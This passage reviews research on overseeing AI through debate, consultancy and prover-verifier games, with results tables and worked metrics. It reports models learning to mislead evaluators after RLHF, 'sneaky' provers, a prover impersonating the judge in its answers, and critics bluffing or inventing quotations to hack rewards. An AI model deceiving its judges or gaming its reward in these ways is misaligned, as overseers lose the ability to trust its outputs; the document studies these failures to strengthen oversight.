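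Arnesen and colleagues also tested two intermediate protocols, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's argument:

| Protocol | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, rated separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, compared side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for most of debate's advantage. Replies added at most two points, and one-turn debates, which had no replies, led to equally accurate verdicts.

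These results fit the theory of verifiable evidence, in which each side has a reason to show what the other leaves out. The gain was small, but the model was also small and received little training.

### People with too little time

People who have all the evidence but only a few minutes to study it count here as verifiers that lack computing power. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well such people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. No opponent pointed out the model's errors.

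In one task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could read the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run their own tests.

For the stories, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

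Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their output more often and made more mistakes:

| Source of the reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
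| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

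When answering questions about a story, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked misleading passages, and made fewer obvious logical errors. Before training, the models' wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all the evaluators' tests, even though they could fail more of the dataset's own tests than before. The programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on the simple tests that the model had learned to pass.

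### A verifier that trains against a dishonest prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the verifier as well as the prover. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main example, the verifier's original training had taken about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Each round had three steps:

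1. The verifier learned to rate correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect solutions that did.
3. Both models returned to their starting weights, and the new solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

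In later rounds, new dishonest provers generally needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, it withstood every attack of up to 8,000 training steps after the initial round. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable until round 4, and training was unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier with the same computation as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the dishonest prover could predict its mistakes. These results suggest that the gap between prover and verifier can be too small as well as too large, although poorly chosen training settings may have contributed.

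Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds. A prover trained only to be correct was the most accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. They were correct more often than the original model's, but less often than those of the correctness-only prover. The gap in accuracy between the two trained provers is called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding it by training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can check them.

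A verifier can evidently learn to resist flawed reasoning, but training this one required the correct answer to every training problem, and overseers of more capable systems would not have those answers.

### Debate training against a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model without using correct answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts provide the reward. Some of the same researchers ran the comparison of nine question sets in 2024.

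The model being trained was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone. The model being trained scored slightly lower at first but soon overtook the judge. Because the judge saw each problem and the full written solution, it mainly lacked computing power.

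In the baseline, Alice solves a problem and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, Bob critiques her solution before the judge votes, and his reward is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model plays both roles and learns from both. In a third condition, a program rewards Alice for matching the correct answer, which gives an approximate upper limit.

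| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues note that its certainty is overstated because the statistics count several attempts at one problem as independent. The more important difference is that, as training continued past the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its highest level with one. Developers without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they could easily train a model for too long.

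#### Measuring the judge's reliability

To track how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

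In an invented example, Alice gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its MCC is 0.58. After more training, Alice is no more accurate, but the judge accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, while the judge's MCC drops from 0.58 to 0.24. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, which makes the damage look smaller. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

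Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. In the baseline, MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward rose, but with debate it stayed stable for much longer.

When trained without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her answers included them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice did not learn to do this. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward favoured attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded.

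#### Weakening the judge

In another test, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited the verdict to fewer than 50 words. This restricted almost only the judge's computation, because its information and weights stayed the same.

The weakened judge was least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when Alice could also answer the critique. With this rebuttal, Alice's accuracy on new problems nearly matched her accuracy in ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. In preliminary tests with the full-strength judge, a rebuttal had made no difference. Extra rounds can therefore help when a judge lacks computing power, although most of the inference-only experiments showed no such benefit.

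The arguments were often poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or said that she had misread the problem, and Alice responded with accusations, writing in capital letters. The judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, but the provers had not learned to debate honestly.

#### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising him in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held steady. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

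A word limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error fully, but length was not the only obstacle to good critiques. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for him to learn from them.

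### Rising accuracy despite a dishonest critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 experiment, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. That team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's final accuracy with debate was between the level reached without a critic and the level reached with correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected right answers after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it first agreed with a solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

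The proposer could still learn because the training method compared each answer's reward with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones before the critic learns to bluff, and 20% and 5% afterwards. If three-quarters of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 39%, but training still favours right answers because they earn more reward than wrong ones. A dishonest proposer does more damage, because if a trick makes wrong answers earn more than right ones, training favours the wrong answers. A dishonest critic could still end the proposer's progress by getting every answer rejected.

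These results come from one training run per condition, and they conflict less with those of Kenton and colleagues than they first appear to. Both teams found that an unrestrained critic exploits the judge. The critic in the Qwen experiment could write several hundred words per turn, while Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150. The Qwen experiment also used a weak judge, and the exploitation was slower and milder when a copy of the original Qwen model judged instead. Bob also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so having the last word does not explain the difference.

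Kenton and colleagues also emphasise that their own model still had new mathematics to learn, whereas the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. They think this led the team using Qwen to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate the effects of training. It studied 28 programming questions, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave its verdict as the probability of a single token, without reasoning first.

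If the judge's scores rank N answers from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), choosing the best of n random draws selects the answer with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers, the one the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of being selected in ten draws, compared with 2% in a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, n, selects more strongly for answers the judge scores highly, without changing the proposer model. The critic's critiques are selected the same way, but for lowering the proposer's score.

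On the programming questions, selecting answers by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. Adding rebuttals further improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference on any task. Arcadia Alignment concluded that most of the benefit came from selecting answers with an ordinary, prompted critic present.

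Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their preliminary tests, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and they consider it essential for Bob to learn alongside Alice.

The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately and can choose only from what the model already writes. It would probably miss a trick like Alice's impersonations, which a model can learn on some problems and use on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that success with the judge carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. A frozen critic may be enough when the answer is picked from ten drafts, but not when the proposer keeps adapting. Neither team has tested this directly, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic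 might matter once the proposer is under more optimization pressure.

### How provers cheat under each asymmetry

The most effective way to cheat depends on what the judge lacks:

| | Judge lacks information | Judge lacks computation or time |
|---|---|---|
| How a prover cheats | Leaves out the passage that would refute its answer | Presents a flawed step or program that looks correct |
| How an honest opponent helps | Shows the missing passage | Points to the flaw |
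| How a dishonest opponent cheats | Quotes selectively, because invented quotations fail the software check | Claims an error that does not exist |

When the prover controls what the judge sees, leaving something out may be enough to mislead the judge. Lang and colleagues' theorem describes how training can favour such omissions by rewarding an agent for results that look better than they are. An opponent with the same documents can supply the missing information.

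A judge that lacks computing power may miss a mistake even when it can see the step that contains it. An honest opponent can help by pointing to the mistake, but a dishonest one can point just as confidently to a correct step, and the judge may be unable to check that step itself. An opponent therefore exposes some false claims but also adds new ones. This may be why the critics in the mathematics experiments learned to bluff, while the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained on hidden stories learned to quote more. The earlier debaters at Anthropic, however, quoted about the same amount throughout training.

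The two kinds of cheating also overlap. The models that Wen and colleagues trained quoted stories selectively even though evaluators had the full text, because the evaluators couldn't check everything in three minutes. An omission can mislead a reader who has no time to look for the missing passage almost as easily as one who has no access to it.

None of the papers on the training experiments reports obfuscated arguments like those in the physics debates. The mathematics solutions may have been too short to contain such arguments, and the story questions rarely required long chains of reasoning.

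The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to what the judge lacked. Debaters arguing about stories had matching roles, so both could use the same persuasive tricks, while the mathematics critics could increase their reward only by getting solutions rejected. The story debaters also had relatively little training. A direct comparison would train the same model in the same roles against two judges, one without the text and one without enough time to reason about it.
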